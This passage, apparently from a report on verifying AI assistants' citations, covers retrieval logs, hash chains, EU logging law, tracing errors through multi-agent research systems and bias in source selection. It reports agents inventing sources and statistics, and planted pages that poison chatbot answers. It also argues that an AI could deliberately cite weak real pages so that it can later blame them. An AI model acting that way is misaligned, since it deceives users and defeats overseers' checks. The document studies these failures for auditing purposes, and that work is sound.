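A fuller check requires access to the training data, which many developers keep private. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches all of it, about 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The tool finds stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the data and keeps those that are long or contain unusual words. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by relevance. This took about 4.5 seconds per answer on average.

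If an OLMo model made the Norvane claim, the tool might find the false sentence "Norvane recalled 40,000 units" in a training document, which would make the excuse plausible. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the output or as evidence for it. The model might have produced the sentence without that document. A shorter match, such as "recalled 40,000 units", could come from a report about another company or from an article denying the Norvane recall, so a user has to read the match in context.

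Finding no match doesn't disprove the excuse either, because a document may have made the same false claim in different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows this weakness in computer code. When the researchers changed the names in a program, OLMoTrace could match only short fragments that many documents shared, and the true source no longer ranked first. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a competing method on a measure of how high the true source ranked.

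A removal test for training data would require retraining the model without the suspected documents, which is far too expensive for settling a single dispute. Statistical methods can estimate a document's influence without retraining, but Liu and colleagues consider them impractical for trillions of tokens. For most commercial models, outsiders can't search the training data for the false sentence, so the assistant's claim about that data remains unverified.

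## Keeping retrieval logs and tracing an error through several agents

An operator can record everything its software fetches while the model works on a question, even though it may not be able to examine the training data. Checks for invented web addresses, misreported articles and unused sources depend on that record. When several agents share the work, the operator also has to record what they pass to one another, because an error can enter at any handover.

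### What to record, and who should write it

In one version of the Norvane case, the assistant opened an article about warehouse inspections and then announced a recall. A checker needs six kinds of information to reconstruct what happened.

| Record | Entry in the Norvane log | Use in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Query | "Norvane refrigerators news" | A search for "Norvane recall" would suggest that the assistant already had the claim in mind |
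| Results returned | Ten titles with addresses and short extracts, in order | Shows what else was within reach, such as a denial by Norvane |
| Pages opened | The inspection article, and one page that failed to load | Separates pages the assistant opened from pages it only saw listed |
| Text delivered to the model | The main text of the article, without menus or adverts | Shows what the model could have drawn on |
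| Snapshot | A stored copy of the page as the site sent it | Preserves the article if the site edits or deletes it |
| Time | Page opened at 09:14, answer written at 09:15 | Shows whether the reading came before the answer |

The text delivered to the model can differ from the snapshot, but operators can easily overlook that text because the two seem identical. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source deep research systems where such differences can arise. MS-Agent sends at most 50,000 characters of a page to the model that summarizes it, and TrajectoryKit sends at most 200,000. A correction at the end of a very long page could therefore appear in the snapshot without reaching the model. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the lead agent can consult a list of titles and addresses that other agents have collected, so it can cite a page after seeing only the title.

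The software that runs the searches should write the log, because a model could invent entries just as some agents invented the files they claimed to have downloaded. It should also record failures. Otherwise, a checker who finds no entry for a page can't tell whether the assistant never tried to open it or tried and got an error.

An agent audit trail also records tool calls, messages between agents and changes to files. The file changes matter because agents don't always hand over their work in messages. AI-Q's lead agent, for example, also reads files its helpers have saved, so Hirsch and colleagues had to work out which helper last wrote each file before they could say where a sentence came from.

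### A common format for the trail

They also had to write separate conversion software for each system they studied, because each one stores its trail differently. A common format would save investigators that work. One candidate is *PROV-DM*, a general model for describing how a piece of data came about. It comes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards. According to W3C's *PROV Primer*, a provenance record describes the things and activities that produced, delivered or otherwise influenced an object.

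The documentation for prov, a Python library for writing such records, explains the three building blocks. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. An *activity* takes place over a period of time and acts on or with entities. An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. Named relations connect them, as in this small record of the Norvane answer:

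| Relation in PROV | What it records here |
|---|---|
| *wasGeneratedBy* | Fetching the page (activity) produced the snapshot (entity) |
| *wasDerivedFrom* | The text delivered to the model (entity) came from the snapshot (entity) |
| *used* | Writing the answer (activity) had the delivered text (entity) as input |
| *wasAssociatedWith* | The assistant (agent) was responsible for writing the answer (activity) |

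Requiring an entity to have fixed aspects is useful for web pages. If the trade site rewrites its article in April, the new version is a separate entity, and nobody can confuse it with the version the assistant read in March.

The operator should be careful about applying *wasDerivedFrom* to the answer itself. Software can log that it cut the delivered text out of the snapshot and that this text was in the model's input, but showing that the answer depended on the text takes a removal or alteration test. If the software automatically recorded every answer as derived from the pages in the input, the trail would mark every citation as faithful without anyone having tested it.

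### Detecting later changes with a hash chain

A log is weak evidence if the operator could have rewritten it after the complaint. A *hash chain* makes such changes detectable. The codes come from a hash function, which also produces the fingerprints in the citation record. In a chain, the software calculates each new code from the new entry and the previous code together:

**code of entry *n* = hash(code of entry *n* − 1, content of entry *n*)**

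The codes below are invented and much shorter than real ones, which often have 64 characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous code | New code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched for Norvane news | 0000 | 4f2a |
| 2 | Opened an article about warehouse inspections | 4f2a | 91c7 |
| 3 | Delivered the article's text to the model | 91c7 | d03e |
| 4 | Model answered that Norvane had recalled 40,000 units | d03e | 68b5 |

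If an employee later changes entry 2 to "Opened an article about a recall", recalculating its code gives, say, 2ab9, which no longer matches the 91c7 stored in entry 3. Deleting entry 2 would also break the match. The employee could hide the change by recalculating every code from entry 2 onwards, but that would change the last code from 68b5. The operator should therefore regularly send the latest code to someone outside the company, who can compare it with the log in a dispute. The outsider doesn't need to see any of the entries. Without that outside copy, an operator that controls the whole log can rebuild the chain or cut off its last few entries unnoticed.

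A hash chain can't reveal an entry that was false when the software wrote it, or one that the software never made. If a fault made the software record the inspection article under another page's address, the chain would preserve the mistake. An agent might also reach a page through a tool that the developers forgot to connect to the log, and the remaining entries would still form an unbroken chain.

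To find such gaps, an operator needs a second record from a different system. For example, the operator can send all of the agent's internet traffic through one gateway that keeps its own list of requests, then compare that list with the log. A request that appears only in the gateway's list points to a missing log entry.

### Changing pages, paywalls, privacy and storage

Hirsch and colleagues took the text of their sources from the systems' logs instead of downloading the pages again, to avoid paywalls, changing content and differences between downloading programs.

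Paywalls can mislead a checker in two ways. If the assistant read an article through a subscription, a checker without one sees only a login page and may conclude that the article doesn't support the claim. If the assistant received only the headline and two sentences, a checker with a subscription may find the claim further down and wrongly assume the assistant read it. Storing exactly what the site sent the assistant prevents both mistakes, although the operator may need the publisher's permission before showing the copy to an outsider.

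Logs also collect private information. The investor's question may reveal which shares he owns, and a question to a medical assistant can reveal far more. The retrieved pages also name people who have never used the system. An operator can limit the risk by storing the text separately and putting only its fingerprint in the chain, so that it can delete the text when the retention period ends without breaking the chain. If someone later produces a copy of the article, investigators can use the fingerprint to check that it is identical to the one the assistant read, but they can't recover the article from the fingerprint alone. The software should also mix a secret random value into each fingerprint, because otherwise anyone could identify a short text, such as a phone number, by trying all the possibilities.

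Storage looks affordable for text. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (Pykälä and Kaski, 2026) found a median of 79 different cited addresses per report from one commercial system. If each page takes up 200 kilobytes, a report's cited pages need about 16 megabytes. An operator producing 1,000 reports a day would accumulate roughly 2.9 terabytes in six months, which fits on a single hard drive. If the operator also saved images and scripts, at 3 megabytes per page, the total would be about 43 terabytes. These page sizes are assumptions, and the system probably also opens pages it doesn't cite, which would raise the totals.

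### Why a second run can't replace the log

An operator without a log might try to reconstruct the assistant's research by asking the same question again. To test how similar repeated results are, Pykälä and Kaski gave Google's deep research system the same open-ended cybersecurity prompt ten times in April 2026, then compared all 45 pairs of reports.

Their measure was *Jaccard similarity*, the number of items two reports share divided by the number of different items that appear in either. Identical lists score 1, and lists with nothing in common score 0. The median for cited addresses was just over 0.01, which is about what two reports with 79 addresses each would score if they shared two.

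The reports overlapped more in subject matter. The median similarity of the names they mentioned, such as organisations, products and hacking groups, was 0.12, which is still low. The overlap varied by type. Countries and hacking groups came up repeatedly, probably because the number of well-known ones is limited, while security products hardly overlapped. The researchers also checked how often two reports mentioned the same name next to a citation of the same address. The median similarity for these combinations was 0.007, and a typical pair of reports shared four out of 678.

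If the investor's question produces different citations in May, that is therefore not evidence that the assistant invented its March source. A second run could also repeat the recall claim and cite a new article for it, which the operator might then mistake for the original source. Removal tests avoid this problem because the tester reruns only the model, using the text saved in the log.

The study covers one system and one prompt, so the figures may be quite different for others. Some addresses may have led to the same page or to pages making the same point, and the web may have changed slightly between runs. Pykälä and Kaski also couldn't tell from Google's interface whether the system had found different pages each time or had found similar pages and cited different ones. Google's retrieval logs would presumably show which had happened.

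### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The relevant events are those that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the systems after their sale and in use.

Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop a system or market it under their own name, to keep these logs to the extent they control them. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system.

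These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, left the wording of the three articles unchanged but set new starting dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems used in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the Act. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples.
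- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI connected with products that come under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

A system on the market before its date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

None of the three articles expressly requires keeping the text of a source. Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces from a distance. Those logs must include the input data that led to a match. For other high-risk systems, a provider could argue that a list of searches and page addresses is enough. The Commission is to issue guidelines on applying Article 12, and these may clarify whether traceability extends to retrieved text.

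The investor's assistant probably isn't a high-risk system, because general company news doesn't obviously fall under any of the listed areas. Even if it were, the provider might be free to delete its log of 12 March in mid-September. The Omnibus also allows the EU's AI Office to order operators under its supervision to retain data and documents needed to check compliance, but this doesn't give investors access to that material. An operator that wants to check whether its assistant is right to blame a source will have to store the source text, either by choice or under a contract with its customers.

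### Testing each agent against its own inputs

Deep research systems commonly divide their work among several agents. A *searcher* summarizes the pages a search returns, a *researcher* writes notes from the searcher's output, and an *orchestrator* directs the work and assembles the final report. Hirsch and colleagues compare this to the game of telephone, in which a message changes as players whisper it along a line.

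To find out which agent introduced an error, the researchers compare each agent's sentences with the material that this particular agent received. They treat the material as correct for the purpose of the test, so an agent that accurately repeats another agent's mistake passes. A judge model, GPT-5 mini, carries out five steps for each sentence:

1. It copies out every passage in the agent's input that supports the sentence. A program confirms that the passages really appear there word for word, and the judge tests whether they entail the sentence together. If the input doesn't fully support the sentence, the verdict is *hallucination*.
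2. It identifies the citations that belong to each supporting passage.
3. It sets aside the passages without citations and repeats the entailment test. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the verdict is *uncited input reliance*.
4. It identifies the citations that belong to the agent's own sentence. If there are none, the verdict is *uncited output*.
5. It keeps only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence, and tests once more. If these passages aren't enough, the verdict is *insufficient citations*. Otherwise the sentence passes.

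For an orchestrator writing about Norvane, the four errors could look like this:

| Verdict | What the researcher's note contained | What the orchestrator wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Inspections at two warehouses, with a citation | A recall |
| Uncited input reliance | A recall, without a citation | A recall, citing an article from another note |
| Uncited output | A recall, with a citation | A recall, without a citation |
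| Insufficient citations | A recall, citing a trade site, and its cause, citing a company filing | Both facts, citing only the trade site |

Here, a statement counts as a hallucination if the agent's input doesn't support it, even if the statement is true. In one report, AI-Q's orchestrator described a Japanese study of what consumers would pay for safer food and added details that none of its inputs supported. Hirsch and colleagues think the information may already have been in the model. The cited web page discusses some of these details, so an ordinary entailment test against the page could have passed them, even though the orchestrator hadn't received them from the other agents.

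To trace an error, the method starts with a sentence in the final report that its citations don't support. It tests the orchestrator first and stops if the orchestrator fails. Otherwise, it follows the supporting passages back to the agent that wrote them and tests that agent in the same way, repeating until it finds an error or reaches an original web page.

### Where the errors began

The researchers applied the method to AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the three highest-ranked open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench in May 2026. They sampled up to ten sentences per agent on each of 20 tasks.

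To check the judge, two annotators independently labelled each of 50 sentences from AI-Q, and a third decided when they disagreed. The method gave exactly the same label as the annotators in 76 per cent of cases, though with only 50 sentences the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63 to 86 per cent. It also selected the same supporting sentences as the annotators in 75 per cent of the relevant cases. Nobody checked the verdicts for the other two systems in this way.

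Tracing an error through three agents requires three correct verdicts. If each had an independent 76 per cent chance of being right, all three would be right about 44 per cent of the time. The real figure is probably higher, since a verdict that is wrong about the type of error can still identify the right agent. Even so, a person should check every link before an operator acts on a single trace.

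| System | Sentences supported by their citations | Agent that introduced the final report's errors | Hallucinations among those errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | Orchestrator 84.7%, researcher 14.8%, searcher 0.4% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | Orchestrator 52.6%, reporter 47.4% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | Orchestrator 100% | 95% |

MS-Agent's reporter drafts the chapters, and its orchestrator then edits them. In AI-Q, 200 errors began at the orchestrator. Hirsch and colleagues classify roughly 31 per cent of these as hallucinations in their summary and 30 per cent in their detailed results. The rest were citation mistakes, so the orchestrator usually had support for what it wrote but did not keep track of where that support came from, or relied on a note that had no source.

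AI-Q's orchestrator was nevertheless more reliable than its researcher. In separate samples of each agent's work, 30.9 per cent of the orchestrator's sentences had an error, compared with 70.8 per cent of the researcher's. Many of the researcher's mistakes presumably never reached the report. The method may also understate the researcher's share of the errors, because it traces each error back from the report and stops at the first failure it finds. If the researcher invented a fact and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator alone.

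Agents that condensed a single page made the fewest mistakes, with error rates between 0.9 and 14.9 per cent. AI-Q's searcher, which summarized up to three pages at once, had errors in 62 per cent of its sentences. Errors seem to be common when agents combine documents, although the agents also used different models. TrajectoryKit, which ran a small model throughout, often attributed precise but invented statistics to real sources.

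MS-Agent made an unusual citation error: its final report contained some internal codes where web addresses should have been. Its agents use these codes to refer to one another's notes. Readers can't look them up, so the researchers treated these citations as missing. An operator with the audit trail could still follow a code to the note and then to the web page.

### Two changes to AI-Q

Hirsch and colleagues used these findings to modify AI-Q in two ways. In one version, they replaced the researcher's notes with extracts copied from the cited pages, because the extracts had an error rate of only 3.8 per cent. In the other, they told the orchestrator not to use information without citations. They tried each change separately on 50 tasks.

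| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Extracts in place of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both changes raised recall by about 5 percentage points and hardly affected the quality of the reports. But the standard errors of the recall figures are between 3.2 and 4.1 points, so the gains could be due to chance. All versions worked on the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison might give a clearer answer, but the researchers don't report one.

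After the added instruction, sentences without any citation fell from 48 to 13 per cent of the orchestrator's errors. The share of the report's errors that began with the researcher rose from 14.8 to 23.0 per cent. An instruction to the orchestrator can't correct a researcher's note that already contains a false claim with a respectable citation.

### Following one sentence back to its origin

One of AI-Q's reports contained this kind of inherited error. It stated that the US Space Force had set up an office for operations between the Earth and the Moon, and that there were plans to integrate tracking data into shared databases. The sentence cited three real articles, and Hirsch and colleagues traced it back through all three agents.

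| Agent | What it wrote | What its input contained | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | There are plans to integrate tracking data into shared databases | A researcher's note making this claim, with citations | Pass |
| Researcher | The office will integrate the data into joint databases and distribute it to military and civilian users | A searcher's summary making this claim, with page addresses | Pass |
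| Searcher | The office will ensure that NASA, allies and others receive the data, which will go into joint databases | Web pages that mention none of these commitments | Hallucination |

Suppose the plan turns out not to exist and a reader complains. The orchestrator still has the researcher's note and its citations in its input, and could blame the articles for the error. That would be false, because the articles never mentioned such a plan. But the orchestrator had received only the note's account of them, so nothing in the trail suggests that it was lying.

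An investigator who looked only at the orchestrator's input would see that the note supported the sentence and might accept the excuse. One who compared only the report with the articles would find the error but might blame the orchestrator for misreading them. With the full trail, an investigator could trace the error to the searcher, whose summary came from Tavily, an outside search service. This doesn't excuse AI-Q, because the system as a whole misreported its sources, and its operator is responsible for fixing that.

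Another trace shows why the operator shouldn't assume that every such claim is invented. AI-Q reported that large public pension investors hold about 6 to 7 per cent of their assets in infrastructure, and cited an OECD report that doesn't support the figures. The researcher had taken them from other documents and attached the wrong citation, which the orchestrator then copied. If the figures proved wrong, the OECD wouldn't be to blame, and a checker would have to examine the other documents.

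Errors can also become harder to recognize as they pass from one agent to another. For a report about Google's cloud software, a researcher agent invented a detailed procedure, including commands that don't appear in the official documentation it cited. The orchestrator condensed this into a vague statement that the software could schedule limits on computing capacity. A reader might have discovered the false commands by trying them, but the final report no longer contained them.

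Before an orchestrator answers a complaint, it should therefore receive the relevant part of the audit trail. In the Space Force case, it could then tell the reader that the claim came from a search summary and isn't in the cited articles.

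## Judging the choice of source when the source did say it

In another version of the Norvane case, the assistant passes every check described so far. The log shows it opened the trade site's article before answering, and the snapshot contains the report of a recall of 40,000 units. When a tester removes the article, the claim disappears from the answer. The assistant's excuse is accurate, but the assistant never mentioned Norvane's denial, which was two lines further down in the same search results.

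### How a support rule leaves room for a bad choice

An assistant can satisfy a rule that asks only for support by citing any page that makes the claim, however unreliable the site.

Suppose each search result has an independent 5 per cent chance of containing a particular false claim. An assistant that opens one result at random will repeat the claim 5 per cent of the time. An assistant that looks for a page making the claim will find one about 40 per cent of the time among ten results (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and about 92 per cent of the time among fifty. Whenever it finds such a page, its citation will pass the entailment test.

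Stricter checks on misreporting could therefore move the problem to the selection of sources. An AI that aimed to mislead would cite a weak but real article instead of inventing one, because the log would expose an invention. If someone later disproved the claim, the AI could blame the site, and the log would show that the site had made the claim. An AI could also end up choosing weak sources without intending to mislead, because developers who reward a model for citations that pass an entailment test also reward it for finding a page that agrees with what it was going to write anyway.

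This is an argument, and none of the experiments below tests whether a model picks a weak source in order to blame it later. They measure related things, such as how search order affects the evidence an agent reads and how readily models accept what they retrieve.

Other people can also supply the weak page. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) studied *data voids*, topics with little or no reliable information on the web. They made up 56 harmless false stories, published one page for each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The planted page appeared in 31 per cent of answers, nearly always with a citation. Only 26.8 per cent of the content that the chatbots used or cited carried a warning. A judge can hardly blame the assistant for using the only page available, but can still ask whether the assistant disclosed that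 its answer rested on one unknown site.

### What a judge can learn from the record

The judge should consider only the information available to the assistant when it answered. The judge can see from the retrieval log that Norvane's denial was among the search results, and can also check there whether the assistant had searched only for news of a recall.

If other results contradicted the claim, the judge has to decide whether they were better sources. For a product recall, a safety regulator's database is better evidence than a trade site, because the regulator keeps the official record. Norvane's denial is harder to weigh, since a company has an interest in denying faults. The assistant could reasonably have believed the trade site over the company, but it had no good reason to leave the denial out.

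The answer itself shows whether the assistant named the source's weakness. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), ChatGPT was asked how many people had signed an online petition against Taiwan's president, and it added that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Meta AI did worse when asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, attributing the story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. According to NPR, pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video impersonating the magazine. If Meta AI had later blamed *Le Point*, it would have accused the wrong publisher. It did mention that it had found no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph and again at the end.

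Several pages that agree may also have a single origin. Suppose a trade site reports a recall 80 per cent of the time when there is one and 5 per cent of the time when there isn't. One report then multiplies the odds of a recall by 16. If the odds of a recall in a given month start at 1 to 999, three independent reports raise the probability to about 80 per cent (16³ = 4,096). If two of the sites copied the third, the three reports count as one and the probability is about 1.6 per cent.

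The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites in 2025, is a large-scale example of such copying. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites republished material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing their own. A judge can check the snapshots for copying by comparing their wording, publication times and links. An assistant that cites three such pages as confirmation has overstated its evidence, even though each page fully supports the claim it is cited for.

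### Search order can slant the evidence

An agent can end up with one-sided sources without trying to. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Search Shapes Conclusions* by fixing a *candidate pool*, the set of documents available for each question. Each document has a score between −1 and 1 for which side of the question it supports and how strongly. The researchers compared the average score of the whole pool with the average score of the documents the agent read.

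Suppose the pool for Norvane contains ten pages. Three report the recall (+1) and seven deny it (−1), so the pool's average is −0.4. If the assistant opens two pages and both report the recall, the average of what it read is +1. That average is off by 1.4 and has the wrong sign.

The researchers ordered the same documents with either supporting or opposing evidence first. Their term for the resulting change in the average is *ranking sensitivity*. One experiment tested two small open models on 200 questions from MS2, a benchmark built on medical reviews, with 3,169 studies. Another tested Open Deep Research, a public research agent, on 36 questions from PERSPECTRUM, a benchmark of debatable claims. The figures for this agent come from the first two documents it selected in each of 216 runs.

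| Measure | Medical questions, documents read | Medical questions, corrected | Public agent, documents read | Public agent, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Ranking sensitivity | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| Wrong direction | – | – | 49% | 31% |

For the public agent, changing the order moved the average by 0.58 on a scale from −1 to 1. In almost half of the runs, the documents the agent read fell into a different category (positive, neutral or negative) from the full pool. The orders were deliberately lopsided, so ordinary search results would probably have a smaller effect.

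The corrected figures come from a method that first predicts the score of every document in the pool, including the unread ones. It then adjusts the average prediction using the documents the agent read:

**Corrected average = average prediction + (1/K) × Σ (actual score − predicted score) / (N × p × s)**

Here *N* is the number of documents in the pool and *K* is the maximum number of search rounds. *p* is the agent's probability of choosing the document, and *s* is its probability of reaching that round. Documents that the agent was unlikely to choose count for more. Because a few documents can change the result a lot, the method's last step moves it towards the average prediction.

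The correction cut the average error by 60.1 per cent for the public agent but by only 9.2 per cent on the medical questions. Most of the public agent's gain came from the predictions, which had an error of 0.24 when used alone, compared with 0.23 for the full method. On the medical questions, the predictions alone did worse than averaging the documents read.

An operator can't easily apply this method to the open web, where nobody knows the full pool of pages or the probability of opening each one. It is simpler for a judge to use the log to score every page the search returned and compare the average with that of the pages the assistant opened. A page and its copies should count once. Xiao and colleagues gave all documents equal weight, though they note that their method can also allow for quality and duplication.

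A large difference still doesn't show that the assistant meant to mislead. In paired runs of the public agent, both runs began with the same query but then read different documents, and by the fourth round 64 per cent of the pairs were using different queries. An assistant that opened the recall article first might then have searched for the cause of the recall and never looked for a denial.

To find out whether the agent's choices caused the slant, a tester has to change those choices and run the search again. Xiao and colleagues did this in 4,800 runs, replacing the agent's selections with random ones or making it search for a fixed number of rounds. The effect of selection was moderately consistent across three repeats, at about 0.68 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. The effect of the agent's decision to stop was hardly consistent, at 0.10, so a tester would learn little from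 a few repeats about whether it stopped too early.

### Whether models trust a record too readily

An agent may also rely on a poor source because of the form the claim arrives in. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, gives the example of an agent that guesses which plan a customer is on and saves the guess. Four days later, a new session retrieves the note as a *tool result*, the message format software uses to return what a lookup found, and the guess now looks like a checked fact.

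Bronder tested a much simpler situation in August 2026. Claude Opus 5 had to give the colour code assigned to an item or abstain, and the conversation contained a false code.

| Experiment | Where the false code appeared | Times Claude gave it |
|---|---|---|
| First | An earlier statement by the model | 0 of 22 |
| First | A tool result | 14 of 24 |
| First | A tool result marked "unchecked" | 15 of 24 |
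| Second | An earlier statement by the model | 0 of 24 |
| Second | A tool result | 7 of 24 |
| Third | A tool result announced in advance | 57 of 60 |
| Third | Plain text announced in advance | 60 of 60 |

Claude adopted the code more readily from a tool result than from its own earlier statement. But when the user had announced both records and told Claude to inspect them, it adopted the code from plain text at least as readily. The experiments therefore don't show that tool results carry special authority. Claude also had no evidence that the code was false, so giving it may have been a sensible way to follow the instructions. The work covers one model and one artificial task, and the rate at which Claude adopted the code from tool results halved between two runs four days apart.

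How often models object to a claim also depends on where the user says it came from. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models in five languages with false statements from exam questions. In some prompts, a student said that a statement came from a textbook, a teacher, a friend or the internet, and asked for search terms or study material on it. The models objected less often to statements attributed to a textbook than to those attributed to a friend. Across all the requests for search terms or papers, they objected in 65.3 per cent of answers.

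Users supplied the attribution in this study, so the results don't show how models treat a retrieved page that claims to quote a textbook. If models treat it similarly, a weak site could gain credibility just by naming a strong source. A judge should therefore trace a record to its author, which may be the agent itself.

### How often chatbots repeat known falsehoods

In mid-July 2026, NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, to test six popular chatbots with internet access on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them. Researchers asked each chatbot two questions about each story, a neutral one and one that assumed the story was true.

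To count as a debunking, an answer had to correct the falsehood at the start, analyse it or its sourcing accurately and reach the right conclusion. The chatbots managed this about three-quarters of the time. The remaining quarter includes muddled answers as well as complete failures, so it overstates how often the chatbots simply repeated the falsehood. Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did. The sources may have misled it, or reliable reports may have been scarce on the questions it got wrong.

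Google objected that such questions are rare in ordinary use and that many of the "failed" answers from its products contained helpful context and links, and DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. The questions were also all in English. In a seven-language NewsGuard audit published in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) found failure rates above 50 per cent in Russian and Chinese, counting refusals to answer as failures.

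NewsGuard's own regular tests give somewhat higher rates. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28 per cent of the time in January 2026. The method helps explain this. Dataconomy's *ai chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025) describes an earlier round that used neutral questions, leading questions and prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards, and most users never write the last type.

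The results of that earlier round also depend heavily on how refusals are treated. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports a rise from 18 per cent in August 2024 to 35 per cent in August 2025. Over the same period, refusals fell from 31 per cent to zero, according to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*. If every answer that was neither false nor a refusal was correct, the share of correct answers also rose, from 51 to 65 per cent.

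The most detailed criticism concerns a NewsGuard report of March 2025, which found that chatbots repeated claims from the Pravda network in 33 per cent of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* objects that NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of prompts, used obscure questions, and mixed claims that chatbots repeated with claims they flagged as disinformation. In the paper's own sample of 416 answers, collected from four chatbots in April 2025, only 5 per cent supported the false claim and 8 per cent cited the network, almost always when the question concerned details that reliable media hadn't covered. The website Ridl replies that these results don't contradict NewsGuard's broader finding, because propaganda does best where other information is scarce.

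These rates cover only chatbots' handling of selected falsehoods, so they don't measure how often an operator's assistant relies on poor sources in ordinary use. The critics' study does show a weakness in how chatbots describe such sources. Thirty answers in the study cited the Pravda network without supporting the false claim. Only one of them explicitly called a Pravda site a source of disinformation, and about a third presented the network's stories as part of a set of "conflicting reports".

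### Lists, ratings and contrary results

An operator can try to prevent poor choices by limiting the assistant to approved sources or blocking known bad ones. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a block list that removed websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from a model's training data. Lists are easy to apply and audit, but they need constant updating. The number of domains and subdomains linked to the network nearly doubled to 182, according to Mezha's Ukrainian news report *ChatGPT, Meta AI та інші чат-боти брешуть вдвічі частіше*. The Decoder reports that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 but then cited the network's posts on the Russian social media platform VK.

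An approved list also excludes accurate small and new sources. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR about conspiracy theories that only a Turkish source had debunked. A list of mainly large English-language publishers would have left out those corrections. New sites already have trouble getting into chatbot answers. Guerra and colleagues' figures imply that planted pages on the least visible new sites almost never appeared in answers, and accurate pages on such sites would presumably do no better.

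Under the second approach, the assistant can cite any site but must rate it in the answer. This keeps new sources available and, like the confidence score in the citation record, commits the assistant to a view of the site in advance. The rating should distinguish a site with a poor record from one with no record, or every new site will look unreliable. Ratings can also make a model too cautious. In Bronder's first experiment, the "unchecked" label didn't reduce the use of false codes, but correct answers fell from 11 of 12 to 3 of 12 in trials where the record was right. The label was added along with nine other fields, so it may not have caused the drop by itself.

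The third approach is a duty to report contrary results, which would have required the assistant to mention Norvane's denial. A checker can enforce it from the log without deciding which source was better. But its effect on readers depends on the wording. *Pushback in a Haystack* also had 300 people rate false statements before and after reading a model's answer. Among English and German speakers, only an explicit correction reliably lowered belief in the statement. Even then, just 46.7 per cent of the English speakers' ratings marked the statement as inaccurate, compared with 28.7 per cent after an indirect objection. Among Chinese speakers, belief changed significantly only after answers that first affirmed the statement and then objected indirectly. For English readers at least, the assistant should state explicitly, beside the recall claim, that Norvane denies it.

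The duty makes answers longer and can give a worthless page the same standing as a good one. An assistant could also avoid the duty by searching so narrowly that it finds nothing contrary. The rule should therefore require at least one search for denials or corrections, which takes more time and computation. Checking can help a great deal when a reliable source exists. In a separate run with a perfectly reliable checking tool, Bronder found that Claude used the tool every time and gave none of the 96 false codes.

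The three approaches would have different effects on stories about Norvane:

| Situation | Approved list | Rating in the answer | Duty to report contrary results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A listed trade site reports a false recall, and Norvane denies it | The false claim gets through | The reader learns that the claim rests on one trade site | The reader sees the denial |
| An unknown site reports a false recall, and the search finds nothing else | The claim is blocked | The reader learns that the site has no record | There is nothing contrary to report |
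| A repair technician's new blog correctly reports a fault, and Norvane denies it | The true claim is blocked | The reader learns that the blog is new but first-hand | The reader sees both accounts |

For general questions, combining the duty to report contrary results with a short rating seems best, because it lets the technician's warning through and also works when the search finds only one page. An operator could still block sites that investigators have tied to a disinformation network. Approved lists make more sense for narrow tasks with an official record, such as looking up a drug dose or confirming that a regulator has announced a recall.

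## Who does the checking and how many claims to audit

A citation rule exposes an assistant's false excuse only if somebody checks whether the assistant followed the rule. An answer with links leaves the checking to readers, who seldom do it.

### How often readers follow the links

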